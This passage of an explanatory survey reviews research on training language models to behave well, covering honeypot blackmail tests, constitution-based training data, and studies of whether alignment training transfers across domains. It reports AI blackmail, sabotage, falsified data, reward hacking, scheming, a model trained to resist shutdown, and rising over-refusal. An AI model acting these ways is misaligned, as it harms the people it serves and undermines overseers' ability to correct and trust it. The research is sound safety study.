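Next they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the assistant refused the bait. Training on a similar amount of this data cut the rate to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of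 examples probably doesn't explain the difference.

Two sample answers illustrate the change. In the first, written without extra instructions, an agent that inspects ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its reply on the rival's poor safety record, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the second, written with the instructions, an agent has a chance to falsify performance data. It says that this would be deceptive and break the rules, and that the metric is unfair. It then plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

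All of this reasoning is in text a user could read. The researchers had turned off the separate hidden reasoning that Claude can produce before it answers.

### Giving the dilemma to the user

The honeypot data was still very close to the test, so Kutasov and colleagues built a second dataset, "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

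In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid says attackers are exploiting the delay caused by a rule that requires human approval for any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network. The architect asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, because it doesn't know the grid and because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should make this decision. But it still helps substantially. It asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse, and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without reducing oversight.

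They describe six steps for making this dataset:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave, into small sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it, for example by removing context that a real user wouldn't give.
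5. Generate an answer, with temporary instructions that encourage the model to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

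The researchers then left out one step at a time. Without step 4, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate. Without step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The answers in that version still addressed ethical dilemmas and came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so a competent first draft was apparently not enough.

### Why training close to a test can spoil it

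Developers use the blackmail test because they can't observe every situation in which a model might misuse its access. A low score is good news only if it reflects how the model behaves in other situations. Training on near-copies of the test can lower the score without changing that behavior much, and the developer then loses a way to detect misuse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a later suite of tests for agents, Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasoning for its behaviour in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. This is consistent with the earlier finding,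 but the two models may differ in many ways besides the honeypot training.

The published scenarios may now be of little use for any developer's models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran a blackmail and a corporate espionage scenario 48 times on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found no harmful actions. The paper suggests that current training covers these well-known scenarios, and recommends harder, less public ones.

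The effect is easier to see in a study where the researchers controlled which tests the training targeted. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of Claude agents invent ways to train ten bad habits, including sycophancy and deception, out of small open models. Each team repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it and checked the score. In one experiment, a team could see its score on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the score on the second fell.

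In the main experiments, the teams optimised three to five scores at once, and the researchers hid another benchmark from the agents. The top method for each of the ten habits beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues also ran audits in which another model invented new scenarios over several turns, and the trained models did better in almost all of them.

The study tests held-out transfer, but some hidden tests differed more from the training than others. For power-seeking, the hidden test used new games from a collection that the agents had already optimised against. For prompt injection, the hidden test switched to an agent with tools. Every hidden test measured the same bad habit as the training, so these results don't show whether training against sycophancy, for example, also reduces deception.

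### What else changed between Anthropic's datasets?

"The reasons matter more than the actions" is a plausible reading of Anthropic's results, but the datasets differed in more than their reasons.

| Training data | Whose dilemma | What shaped the answers | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honeypots | The model's | A filter that removed failures | 15% |
| Honeypots with temporary instructions | The model's | Instructions about honesty, norms and human authority, then the filter | About 3% |
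| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | The user's | Instructions to follow the constitution | 19% |
| Full difficult advice | The user's | The same instructions, then a rewrite | About 1% |

In the two honeypot sets, the plain answers also contained some reasons, such as the ship inspector's mention of integrity. The answers written with instructions sometimes described better *actions*, such as documenting an unfair metric and taking it to the right people. Learning these actions may help a model under pressure even if it learns nothing from the ethical argument.

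The plain answers may also have taught Sonnet 4 little, because they came from its ordinary behaviour and it already refused the bait in most test runs. SFT changes a model less when the model already assigns the training text a high probability. The temporary instructions produced text that the model would have been less likely to write without them. The plain transcripts also averaged about 3,000 tokens, all weighted equally in SFT, so a brief refusal could be a tiny part of what the model was trained on. A longer discussion of the choice gives the model more relevant text to learn from. If this is right, the reasoning does help, but partly because it is unfamiliar and long.

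The prompt before the answer matters too. In one variant, the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before highly aligned answers and kept it there during training, which reduced misbehaviour further. This may be because the model learned to behave well even when its instructions encouraged misbehaviour, as they do in the honeypots.

The last two rows of the table are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the rewrite. But a rewrite can change the advice, the tone and the level of detail as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues therefore show that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but not which of these changes is responsible.

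The difficult-advice data is also closer to the test than it looks. The researchers started from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The data therefore covered the same subject as the test in a different role and format. The result is still much more interesting than success on near-copies, because a model that only ever gave advice in the data became less likely to do harm itself. It is weaker evidence that good advice on an unrelated subject would have the same effect.

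### Holding the action fixed

A better test of whether reasons matter would keep the questions and recommended actions the same and change only the explanations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) comes close to this with small models.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 150 maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then asked it about other topics, such as gifts and technical problems. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate was just as high when the training loss ignored the boxed answers, so the model didn't need direct training on them.

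That result is weaker support for stating the reason than it looks, because two openings that don't mention boxes also raised the rate. A neutral one, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%, and "I always put my full effort into every question" raised it to 44.5%. de la Fuente and Conmy don't know why these work, though they suspect that the first encourages the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer. They also found that starting a model's reply with the sentence about boxes makes the model more likely to use one. So the "reason", which states a policy without explaining why anyone would want a box, may work largely as an instruction that the model writes to itself and then follows.

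A second experiment used actual reasons. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for answers to everyday questions that involve animals, such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider. All versions recommend moving the spider outdoors. One says that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the control says that moving the spider is simple and avoids a mess. The researchers then trained models on 2,500 answers of one kind or the other. The model trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions, but didn't bring up animals in answers about coding.

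The control answers also give reasons, so the experiment compares two kinds of reasons. It shows that when the advice is the same, the reasons given for it affect what a model learns, which is the most direct support for Anthropic's claim. But the judge scored how much concern for animals each answer showed, so a model that had learned to talk about animal suffering would score well even if it made the same recommendations as the control model.

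Explaining the reasons behind a lesson can make it carry over further even when the lesson is bad. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. The version trained on the most explicit reasons for staying in operation resisted shutdown most strongly in new scenarios.

Who writes the explanation also matters. When GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the answers, the small model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60%. When the small model rewrote them itself, it scored 67% to 69%, but it learned the target behaviour less strongly than from GPT-4.1's versions. Anthropic mostly avoided this trade-off because Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the answers used to train it.

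Changing the training method can also improve the result, and may sometimes matter more than better answers. In a case study on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited some of their Claude agents to plain SFT but let them choose almost any data. The best result closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. This rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the full set of token probabilities from a "teacher" version of itself, and to 26.4% with no limits on the method. The case study covered only one small model and one bad habit, and the agents couldn't borrow answers from a stronger model.

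The same team had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, not carefully rewritten ethical discussions. Training on them brought the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had chosen the data by repeatedly checking the results of this kind of audit.

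### An earlier method: citing the rules

Before Anthropic did, OpenAI gave a model instructions while it wrote training answers and then removed the instructions. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes OpenAI's use of this method for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It shows the model a request together with the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that can see the policy filters the results. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the prompt and trains the model with SFT on the request, reasoning and answer, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. It then runs RL with the same reward model. People write the policies but don't have to write or label the answers.

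OpenAI argues for this much as Anthropic does. A model that sees only labelled examples has to work out the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leaves it unsure about borderline cases. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the final model never saw the written principles.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in code how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing him. The o1 model decodes the request, recalls that the policy forbids help with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. However, o1 also reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the policy.

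The o1 model refuses on the grounds that a rule forbids the request. After the difficult-advice training, Claude refuses in the blackmail scenario on the grounds that coercing someone with private information is manipulative and that an AI that did so would deserve to be shut down. A rule is easier to check, but an ethical argument can apply to cases that no rule covers. No experiment described here directly compares the two kinds of reasons.

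Later researchers have used the method to pass reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones. One example, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), found that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, and attributed unsafe behaviour in the trained models to their base models.

### Teaching the character through documents and stories

An answer has room for only a few reasons. If reasons are what help, a developer might do better to describe the whole character they come from. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with text that contains no demonstrations. They continued training a pretrained model on documents written by Claude, then turned it into an assistant with a small set of ordinary conversations.

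Many of the documents are blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discuss Claude's constitution. Some criticize it, because the researchers wanted the variety of real writing. Other documents are stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of about 12,000 stories, an AI with good "mental health" sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its thoughts. None of the stories specifically targets blackmail.

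A large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting point is much higher than the 22% above because it is for blackmail alone, in a model with little training as an assistant, so we can't tell from these two sets of results which method is better. In a related series of runs, the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Adding the mental-health stories to the earlier documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The benefits added up when the researchers combined methods, and remained after a further stage of RL.

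When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, the models remembered less of the constitution and invented more. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models get used to absorbing facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a conversation may teach them that the assistant tends to make up claims about itself. Documents had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values.

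A model can know the constitution without following it. Models that remembered more of it also blackmailed less often, but many of them had trained on more text, which could explain the difference. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked about "Claude's" beliefs and about its own.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives a reason for caution about how such documents work. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, and another on 230,000 about AIs that make bad ones. The documents often explain why the AI chose as it did. A third copy skipped this stage. All three copies then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

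On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most tests in conversation, the "good" and "bad" documents had similar effects, and both did as well as or better than no documents. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly, though the model trained on the "good" documents did better on the blackmail test.

OpenAI suggests that stories about bad AIs help because both sets of documents make the subject of AI alignment more prominent in the model, which might then learn good behaviour more efficiently during RL. Anthropic's first story experiment can't rule out the same explanation, because its comparison model wasn't trained on any stories. A better control would be a model trained on an equal number of stories in which the AI behaves badly, or on stories about people. Kutasov and colleagues say they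 don't know what the stories need to contain, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

The difference in results may also come from what the documents describe. OpenAI used many variations on fictional dilemmas, while many of Anthropic's documents describe Claude, the character the model later has to play. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can lead two models to adopt different values even when their later fine-tuning is identical. Anthropic's models also had at least some safety training afterwards, which might be what makes the documents useful.

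Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and other companies may get different results. Their tests cover only some possible failures. They don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking if the RL tasks encourage it. They also changed other things between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, including adding tool definitions to safety conversations, so the improvement in released models isn't evidence for any single method.

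### Who decides what is good in a specialist domain?

For the difficult-advice data, Claude used Anthropic's constitution as the standard for a good answer. That may be reasonable for questions about honesty or oversight. It is much riskier for the antidepressant question, where a rewrite could improve the ethics of an answer without correcting a clinical mistake. Specialist answers need to be checked by someone who can tell whether the reasons they give are true.

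OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 for conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal responses, rating the safety of answers from different models, or advising on the overall approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides describing good and bad responses, and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

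In one published example of what such a guide has to balance, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. A kind answer could easily reinforce the delusion, but a blunt correction could drive him away. The model's answer takes his fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and offers a calming exercise. It explains that stress can produce such feelings, then suggests contacting a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

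The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI's automated test for mental health showed a larger improvement, with compliance rising from 27% to 92%. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the two comparisons used different earlier models and different conversations. But the automated test measures agreement with OpenAI's own guides, which also shaped the training. The clinicians' judgement is more independent, although they also helped with the project.

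The experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so a single "correct" answer may mostly reflect which expert wrote it. Curators could drop the disputed cases, but those may be the ones where the model most needs guidance. They could also record each expert's reasons, which would help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about how much risk a patient should be free to take. OpenAI doesn't say how it handled disagreements in its training data.

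General-purpose data contains too few examples of some values, so specialists have to supply the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six public preference datasets for pairs that illustrate 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each value and dropped 17 values because the datasets didn't have enough.

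In law and finance, the right answer often depends on where the user lives and when they ask. Texas and Scotland, for example, have different rules on whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler. A model trained on correct answers from one country could give confident but wrong answers about another. The lesson that should carry over is to find out which law applies before giving advice, so a good answer should make that step explicit.

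Chen and colleagues include a small test of transfer between legal regimes. One of the ten bad habits they study is revealing or using personal information inappropriately. The hidden benchmark for this habit consists of cases under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They kept GDPR cases out of the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. The best method beat the untrained model on these cases too. But privacy rules in different places have much in common, so this is probably easier than transfer between two countries' tenancy laws.

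## Does good behaviour learned in one domain spread to others?

Chen and colleagues tested each model only for the bad habit that its training had targeted. A harder test changes both the subject and the kind of failure. For example, researchers could use health conversations to train a model not to claim more than it knows, then measure whether it becomes less likely to rig a software test.

In 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice began to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. This is called emergent misalignment. Emergent alignment would be the reverse, where training on a narrow set of good answers makes a model behave well more broadly.

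Emergent alignment is harder to detect than emergent misalignment, because most starting models already behave fairly well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o models trained on bad advice with others trained on good advice in the same domains. Only the bad advice caused broad misalignment. But a test that counts misaligned answers can't show much improvement in a model that rarely gives any. An experiment on emergent alignment therefore needs either tests that good models still fail, which OpenAI used, or a starting model that behaves badly, which Del Pinal and colleagues used.

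### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed that models that score well on one alignment test tend, weakly, to score well on others. To see whether training could improve whatever the tests have in common, they chose 15 traits to train. Some are standard concerns in AI safety, such as truthfulness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). Others, such as "dense usefulness" (fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer), are closer to ordinary competence.

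They combined these traits with 12 domains, including health, law, creative writing, mathematics and national security. For each training conversation, a language model received a description of one trait and one domain and wrote a realistic situation in which the trait would be hard to maintain. For truthfulness, a health situation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim, and a science situation might call for separating measured results from assumed ones. The researchers steered the model towards competing values, hostile framing and uncertain facts, so that neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be a good response.

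The conversations made up 5% of the data in an RL run, and OpenAI's standard RL data made up the other 95%. The comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of RL compute, but trained only on standard data.

This comparison is important because RL can raise alignment scores without any alignment data. In OpenAI's earlier study of documents about well-behaved AIs, scores on every chat test of alignment except the blackmail test rose during RL, even without safety training. If Jagadeesh and colleagues had only compared their model before and after training, they might have credited the new conversations with gains that came from RL alone.

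On new conversations of the same type, the average score rose from 0.406 for the baseline to 0.607. All seven traits tested improved. Corrigibility, which had the lowest baseline score, rose from 0.264 to 0.468.

They then ran 53 outside evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, which covered deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The trained model scored significantly worse than the baseline on three evaluations.

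The tests are closer to the training than this variety suggests. One of the 12 training domains was AI research, including agent design, oversight and safety mechanisms. A model trained on conversations about overseeing AI systems is partly prepared for a test about evading oversight. The full mixture also covered so many subjects that few evaluations could fall entirely outside it, so the runs that removed domains are more informative.

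### Training on health alone

In one such run, the 5% came entirely from health conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the result initially surprised them and partly inspired the study.

The health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average. Fourteen of the gains were significant, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation. The paper's introduction calls the 17 improved evaluations non-health tests, but its results section also mentions gains on medical safety rubrics, so a few of the 19 may be closer to the training than the rest.

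The paper gives individual scores for four tests that clearly aren't about health. Higher scores are better on all four. The last column gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Avoiding deception, judged from the model's reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |
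| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% |

The coding result is the most striking, because conversations about symptoms or medication do not teach a model how to handle an impossible programming task. OpenAI describes tasks of this kind in its earlier study. The problem demands something unachievable, such as an impossibly short program, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

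The gain on general misalignment was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). This test seems to be the closest counterpart to the ones that revealed emergent misalignment, so the evidence is weakest where the two effects should be most similar. However, the baseline already scored 0.840, which left limited room for improvement.

A second run removed health and science from the 5%. This model still improved about as much as the one trained on the full mixture across ten health and mental-health evaluations, some of which use rubrics written by physicians. It probably had the medical knowledge already, since it can't have learned medicine from conversations about law or engineering, and OpenAI says it adds health data to its models at several stages of training. The new conversations may have made the model more careful in using that knowledge, for example by admitting uncertainty or asking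 about a missing fact.

Together, these runs are good evidence that the model learned more than facts about the domain it was trained on. After health-only training it also cheated less at coding, which learning facts such as how to taper an antidepressant would not explain.

The health-only data covered one subject but rewarded several kinds of good conduct. No run trained a single trait in one domain, such as caution in health, and then tested a different trait in another domain. Such a run would more closely match the experiments on emergent misalignment, where the training data often contains a single kind of bad answer.

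The comparison also doesn't show when the two models diverged. RL can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns reward. If the standard data included coding tasks with exploitable tests, the baseline may have learned to cheat during training, while the health conversations kept the other model from doing so. The health data would then have preserved good behaviour that was already there, which would still be useful to a developer but differs from creating good behaviour in a new domain. Scores from before RL would help to separate these explanations.

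### The reward, refusals and general ability

The new conversations differed from standard data in both their subject matter and the behaviour being rewarded. To separate the two effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations, but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. So seeing difficult ethical situations wasn't enough unless the model also received higher rewards for handling them well. The control doesn't show which of the rewarded traits produced the gains. A reward for caution alone might have produced some of them.

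Caution is a serious rival explanation because the trained model refused more often than the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. Some of the larger increases are harder to defend as appropriate caution. Refusals rose from 0.7% to 8.5% on a medical question-answering test. On a test of emotional reliance, the model got a perfect score, but its refusal rate rose from 7% to 40%.

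To check whether refusals explain the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts that both answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. They conclude that refusals don't account for the improvement.

Seven of the 20 evaluations in that average measure traits that the model trained on, and these improved by about 0.20 on average. The other 13 improved by about 0.06 on average, with the largest gain on impossible coding (0.218). The scores for deception in the model's reasoning and for scheming hardly changed (−0.003 and +0.002). So the training did improve some behaviour it didn't target, but these gains were much smaller than the overall average and very uneven.

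The check could hide real improvement because it drops every prompt that either model refused, and refusing may be the right response to an invitation to deceive someone. But the paper gives this breakdown only for the multi-domain model, so it's unclear how much of the health-only model's gain on deception would remain under the same check.

A third possibility is that the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. Sixteen of the 53 outside evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The multi-domain model did better on 14 of them, by 3.6 points on average. If the 9.1-point average gives every evaluation equal weight, the average gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. The improvement therefore extends to realistic data but is much smaller there, perhaps because the model recognises artificial tests, or because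 those tests target failures that are rare in ordinary use.

The multi-domain model also did unexpectedly better than the baseline on some tests of ability. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA, a science test, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training didn't damage the model's abilities, but the results also make the alignment gains harder to interpret. The seven-point gain in software engineering is close to the average gain on the alignment tests, so the training may have improved something more general, such as checking one's work. A model that checks its work would probably make fewer false claims even if its aims were no more honest.

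The paper's appendix reports a less favourable result from separate tests of whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning could catch bad behaviour. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on scheming and from 91.3% to 67.8% on deceptive tool use, but the two models had nearly the same rate on impossible coding tasks (49.7% and 47.3%). This conflicts with the large gain on impossible coding in the main results. The difference may come from how the two evaluations select tasks or count cheating. It would be useful to know the reason, because the main coding result is the study's best single example of distant transfer.

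The paper describes one trained model for each condition, and its error bars reflect variation between test samples. They don't show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training with a different random seed. Chance effects in one training run could shift many scores at once, because all the tests for a condition use the same model.

Even so, the generic-helpfulness control and the two runs with missing domains are strong evidence that the rewarded behaviour spread beyond the subject it was trained on. The multi-domain model was also more resistant to hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning comparison used a weaker baseline.

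### From harassment to chemical weapons

Del Pinal and colleagues used a much smaller model with far more room to improve. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open pretrained model, to follow instructions, without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 test requests from HarmBench, a public collection covering weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation and other illegal or dangerous acts.

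They then used SFT on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half answers to harmful requests. In the narrow version, the harmful requests all came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. In the broad version, they came from many categories.

As in Constitutional AI, a larger model had rewritten the harmful drafts to follow a set of principles. The researchers repeated the experiment with four constitutions, one based on the consequences of actions, one on duties, one on virtues, and a "subordinate" one on serving human authority. In one training request, a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four constitutions led to a refusal and a better alternative, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer cited harm to the whole team, for example, while the duty-based answer cited the co-worker's inviolable dignity.

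The researchers held out one category for each narrow model to make the transfer test cleaner. They had two model judges check 700 harassment requests for chemical or biological content, and removed the two that contained any. They found no misinformation among 700 requests about illegal acts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over five attempts at each request.

| Constitution | Broad training, all tests | Harassment only, all tests | Harassment only, chemical and biological | Illegal acts only, all tests | Illegal acts only, misinformation |
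|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Consequences | 7.8 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Duties | 6.3 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 15.2 |
| Virtues | 4.4 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.4 | 28.9 |

Even the worst narrow model, the subordinate model trained on harassment, gave 56 percentage points fewer harmful answers than the starting model. The effect spread to categories outside the training data but was weaker there. After harassment training with the virtue constitution, the model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of harassment requests, but to 37.3% of cybercrime requests and 44.3% of chemical and biological ones. A developer who tested only on harassment would have badly overestimated the model's safety.

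Training on illegal acts transferred better, perhaps because the category is broad. It may also overlap with other categories more than the labels suggest. For example, one of the study's chemical and biological test prompts asks where to buy party drugs, which resembles a request about an ordinary illegal act about as much as one about a weapon. This overlap may explain why the models trained on illegal acts did about as well on chemical and biological requests as the broadly trained models, and sometimes slightly better.

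Del Pinal and colleagues mainly ask whether some ethical theories transfer better than others. The virtue-based model was the safest after broad training, but the consequentialist one was the safest after training on harassment. They conclude that developers should measure both how well a constitution performs on familiar categories and how well it transfers. That is sensible advice, but the evidence for this change in ranking is weak. The gap between the consequentialist and virtue-based models was only 3.5 points, and the significance tests counted five answers to the same request as five independent results, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

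### Could the model simply have learned to refuse?

A habit of refusing could explain most of the drop in harmful answers. Most of the training answers to harmful requests were refusals, and the judge marked any refusal as safe. A model that refused every HarmBench request would therefore have scored 0%, the best possible score.

The 500 helpful examples should discourage a model from refusing everything, but they may do little to stop it from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. The study didn't test for over-refusal, so we can't tell whether its models learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or just to refuse requests that contain alarming words.

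*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that training an open model to refuse requests for political persuasion improved safety in other domains but also increased wrongful refusals.

The study also lacks a control model trained on the same 500 requests with a one-sentence refusal in place of each reasoned answer. If that model did equally well, the ethical reasoning would have added nothing to the safety scores. Del Pinal and colleagues show that their models adopted some of the ethical views in their constitutions, which stock refusals wouldn't teach. But the models could also have learned a habit of refusing, and that habit alone could explain the safety result.

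This control would take little work or computing time. The researchers released their code, and they estimate that retraining every model in the paper would take a few hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The model saw refusals only for harassment but learned to refuse harmful requests in general, including those for malware and weapons. This is still a form of transfer, since the model must at least treat these requests as similar. But refusing harmful requests is much simpler to learn than acting carefully or honestly, and we can't predict from it how the model will handle the firmware for the 400 pump controllers, where the request is legitimate and the danger is in how the model carries it out.

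### From bioethics to fishing quotas

A small project for a Harvard course on AI safety trained a model on medical ethics questions and tested it on environmental policy, two domains in which refusal would be useless.

The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model already post-trained as an assistant. GPT-4o wrote 50 bioethics questions, such as whether to pay for expensive fertility treatments when basic prenatal care is underfunded. It then varied details like the treatment or the patient's age to bring the total to about 6,000. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, with instructions to follow the four standard principles of bioethics: respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

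GPT-4o then scored the trained model's answers to 50 questions about environmental policy. The average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, and the coherence score rose from 81.8 to 84.9. An earlier attempt with about 600 training examples had failed.

In one example, the models were asked whether to enforce fishing quotas even if communities lose their livelihood. The original model listed arguments on both sides without reaching a conclusion, and gave the long-term health of fish stocks as both an advantage and a disadvantage. The trained model gave a shorter answer and took the position that any quotas should protect livelihoods. GPT-4o scored the first answer 75 and the second 85. The second answer is arguably better, but it's debatable whether it is more *ethical*. The trained model seems mainly to have learned to address the question.

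GPT-4o also wrote the training questions and answers, wrote the test questions, and graded the student model's answers. A student that had picked up GPT-4o's way of organising an answer might score higher for that reason alone. The narrow confidence intervals don't address this. They come from judging each answer repeatedly, so they give little indication of how the student would do on new policy questions.

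A second experiment in the same project strengthens this doubt. The students had the small model answer 6,000 everyday prompts from a public dataset, then trained it on its own answers. The training data had no special ethical content, yet the model's alignment score on a standard set of questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9. The test questions differed from those in the bioethics experiment, but if training on ordinary answers can raise the score by 11 points, a 5-point rise after bioethics training isn't good evidence that ethical principles transferred.

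The project could have tested this by training a model on GPT-4o's answers to 6,000 medical questions with no ethical content, then asking it the same policy questions. As it stands, the very small experiment usefully shows how to set up such a test.

### How far did each effect travel?

The three experiments are hard to combine into one estimate because they differ in almost everything except their general question.

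| Experiment | Starting model | Training | What changed in the test | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health only | An OpenAI model with the company's standard training | RL, with health conversations as 5% of the data | Subject, format, kind of failure and grader | Several traits in the training data; no repeated runs described |
| Del Pinal and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, no safety training | SFT on 1,000 examples, half of them safety examples from one category | Category of harmful request | Refusal could explain the scores |
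| Harvard course project | 1 billion parameters, already an assistant | SFT on about 6,000 examples | Subject of the policy question | Better answers in general could explain the scores |

The size of an effect is a poor measure of how far the training transferred. Del Pinal and colleagues found by far the largest drop in bad behaviour, but they started with a model that would help with nearly anything, and every test involved the same decision as training, whether to help or decline. OpenAI's average gain was much smaller, and its model had less room to improve, but the gain appeared on tests that required quite different behaviour from the training conversations.

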